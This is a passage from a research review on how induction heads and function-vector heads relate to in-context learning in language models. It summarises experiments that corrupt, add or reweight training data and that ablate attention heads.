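Across all four models, corrupting parallel phrases reduced accuracy by 51.1 percent in relative terms, compared with 1.5 percent for the same amount of random corruption. The drop was still 37.9 percent when the corruption spared pairs ending in the same two tokens, so exact repeats can't account for most of the effect. Corrupting other tokens that depend on distant context lowered accuracy by 17.5 percent.

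A model might also fail because it no longer knows the words or rules that a task requires. To check this, Chen, Zhao and colleagues finetuned the models on 128 examples of each task. Models trained on text with corrupted parallel phrases did about as well as those trained on randomly corrupted text (49.9 versus 50.4 percent for the smallest model, and 62.4 versus 62.1 percent for the largest). Corrupting parallel phrases therefore seems to harm learning from the prompt more than knowledge of the tasks.

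The GPT-2 models could already learn from examples before the experiment, so this shows that training on corrupted phrases can remove that ability, which isn't quite the same as showing that intact phrases created it. Random endings may have taught the models that patterns in the context are unreliable, so they stopped following them. This could also explain why accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8 percent even when the researchers kept the exact repeats. HAPAX avoids this problem because it leaves the text uncorrupted and trains the model from scratch.

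The two studies are compatible. HAPAX would keep "2013" in the loss as long as "in 2013" hadn't occurred before, so the model can still learn from many parallel phrases with different endings. The stricter variant omits tokens that resemble earlier ones, which probably removes more of these phrases, and its accuracy on abstractive tasks with standard prompts was much lower. A direct test would compare a model trained from the start with only the non-repeating parallel phrases left out of the loss to one trained with the same number of random tokens left out.

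### Adding repetition to the training text

If stronger induction heads helped with few-shot tasks in general, extra training on copying should improve performance. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short copying exercises into the pretraining text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The probability of inserting one before a piece of text started at 50 percent and fell steadily to zero. Other models were trained with exercises in copying in reverse, or with a mixture of both kinds. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, and the results are averages over three seeds.

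The exercises hardly changed scores on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best of the altered models scored 24.3 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for the model trained only on natural text. On 19 simple tasks of the kind Todd and colleagues used, the altered and natural-text models did about equally well at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

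Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible doesn't make the model depend on it. Disabling the strongest 2 percent of induction heads in each layer lowered the score on the simple tasks by 19.5 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, and by 14.5 percent in the one also trained on forward copying. Disabling random heads lowered the score by 4.0 and 2.6 percent, respectively. Sabry and Belz did not separate induction heads from FV heads, so some of the damage may come from heads that act as both.

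The results at 1 billion parameters are also a poor test of the effect of stronger induction heads, because the natural-text model had higher early peaks in its induction scores than the models that had practised copying. The altered models predicted ordinary text slightly worse, perhaps because the exercises replaced some of the natural text. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that more copying practice improves few-shot learning, but it can't show what stronger induction heads would do if everything else stayed the same.

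Other researchers have altered the data to control induction heads themselves. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) weighted parts of a small language model's training data differently, and so sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of the induction circuit. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training texts most affected induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing high-influence texts, up to 10 percent of the training texts, delayed the formation of the heads, and duplicating such texts sped it up. The same changes to random texts had little effect.

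In these experiments, in-context learning improved when induction heads got stronger and declined when they got weaker, which Chen, Luo and Pan describe as direct causal evidence that the two are linked. But they measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on late and early tokens, and the HAPAX results suggest that copying dominates this measure. The experiments therefore support the claim that induction heads help models predict repeated text, but they don't test whether slowing the formation of induction heads also slows abstractive learning.

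How much a model depends on induction heads can also vary with how it is trained. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with models that gain layers during training or use the same layers repeatedly. Disabling a larger share of induction heads, while sparing the top 2 percent of FV heads, reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The ablations came after training, so they can't show whether induction heads helped the FV heads form.
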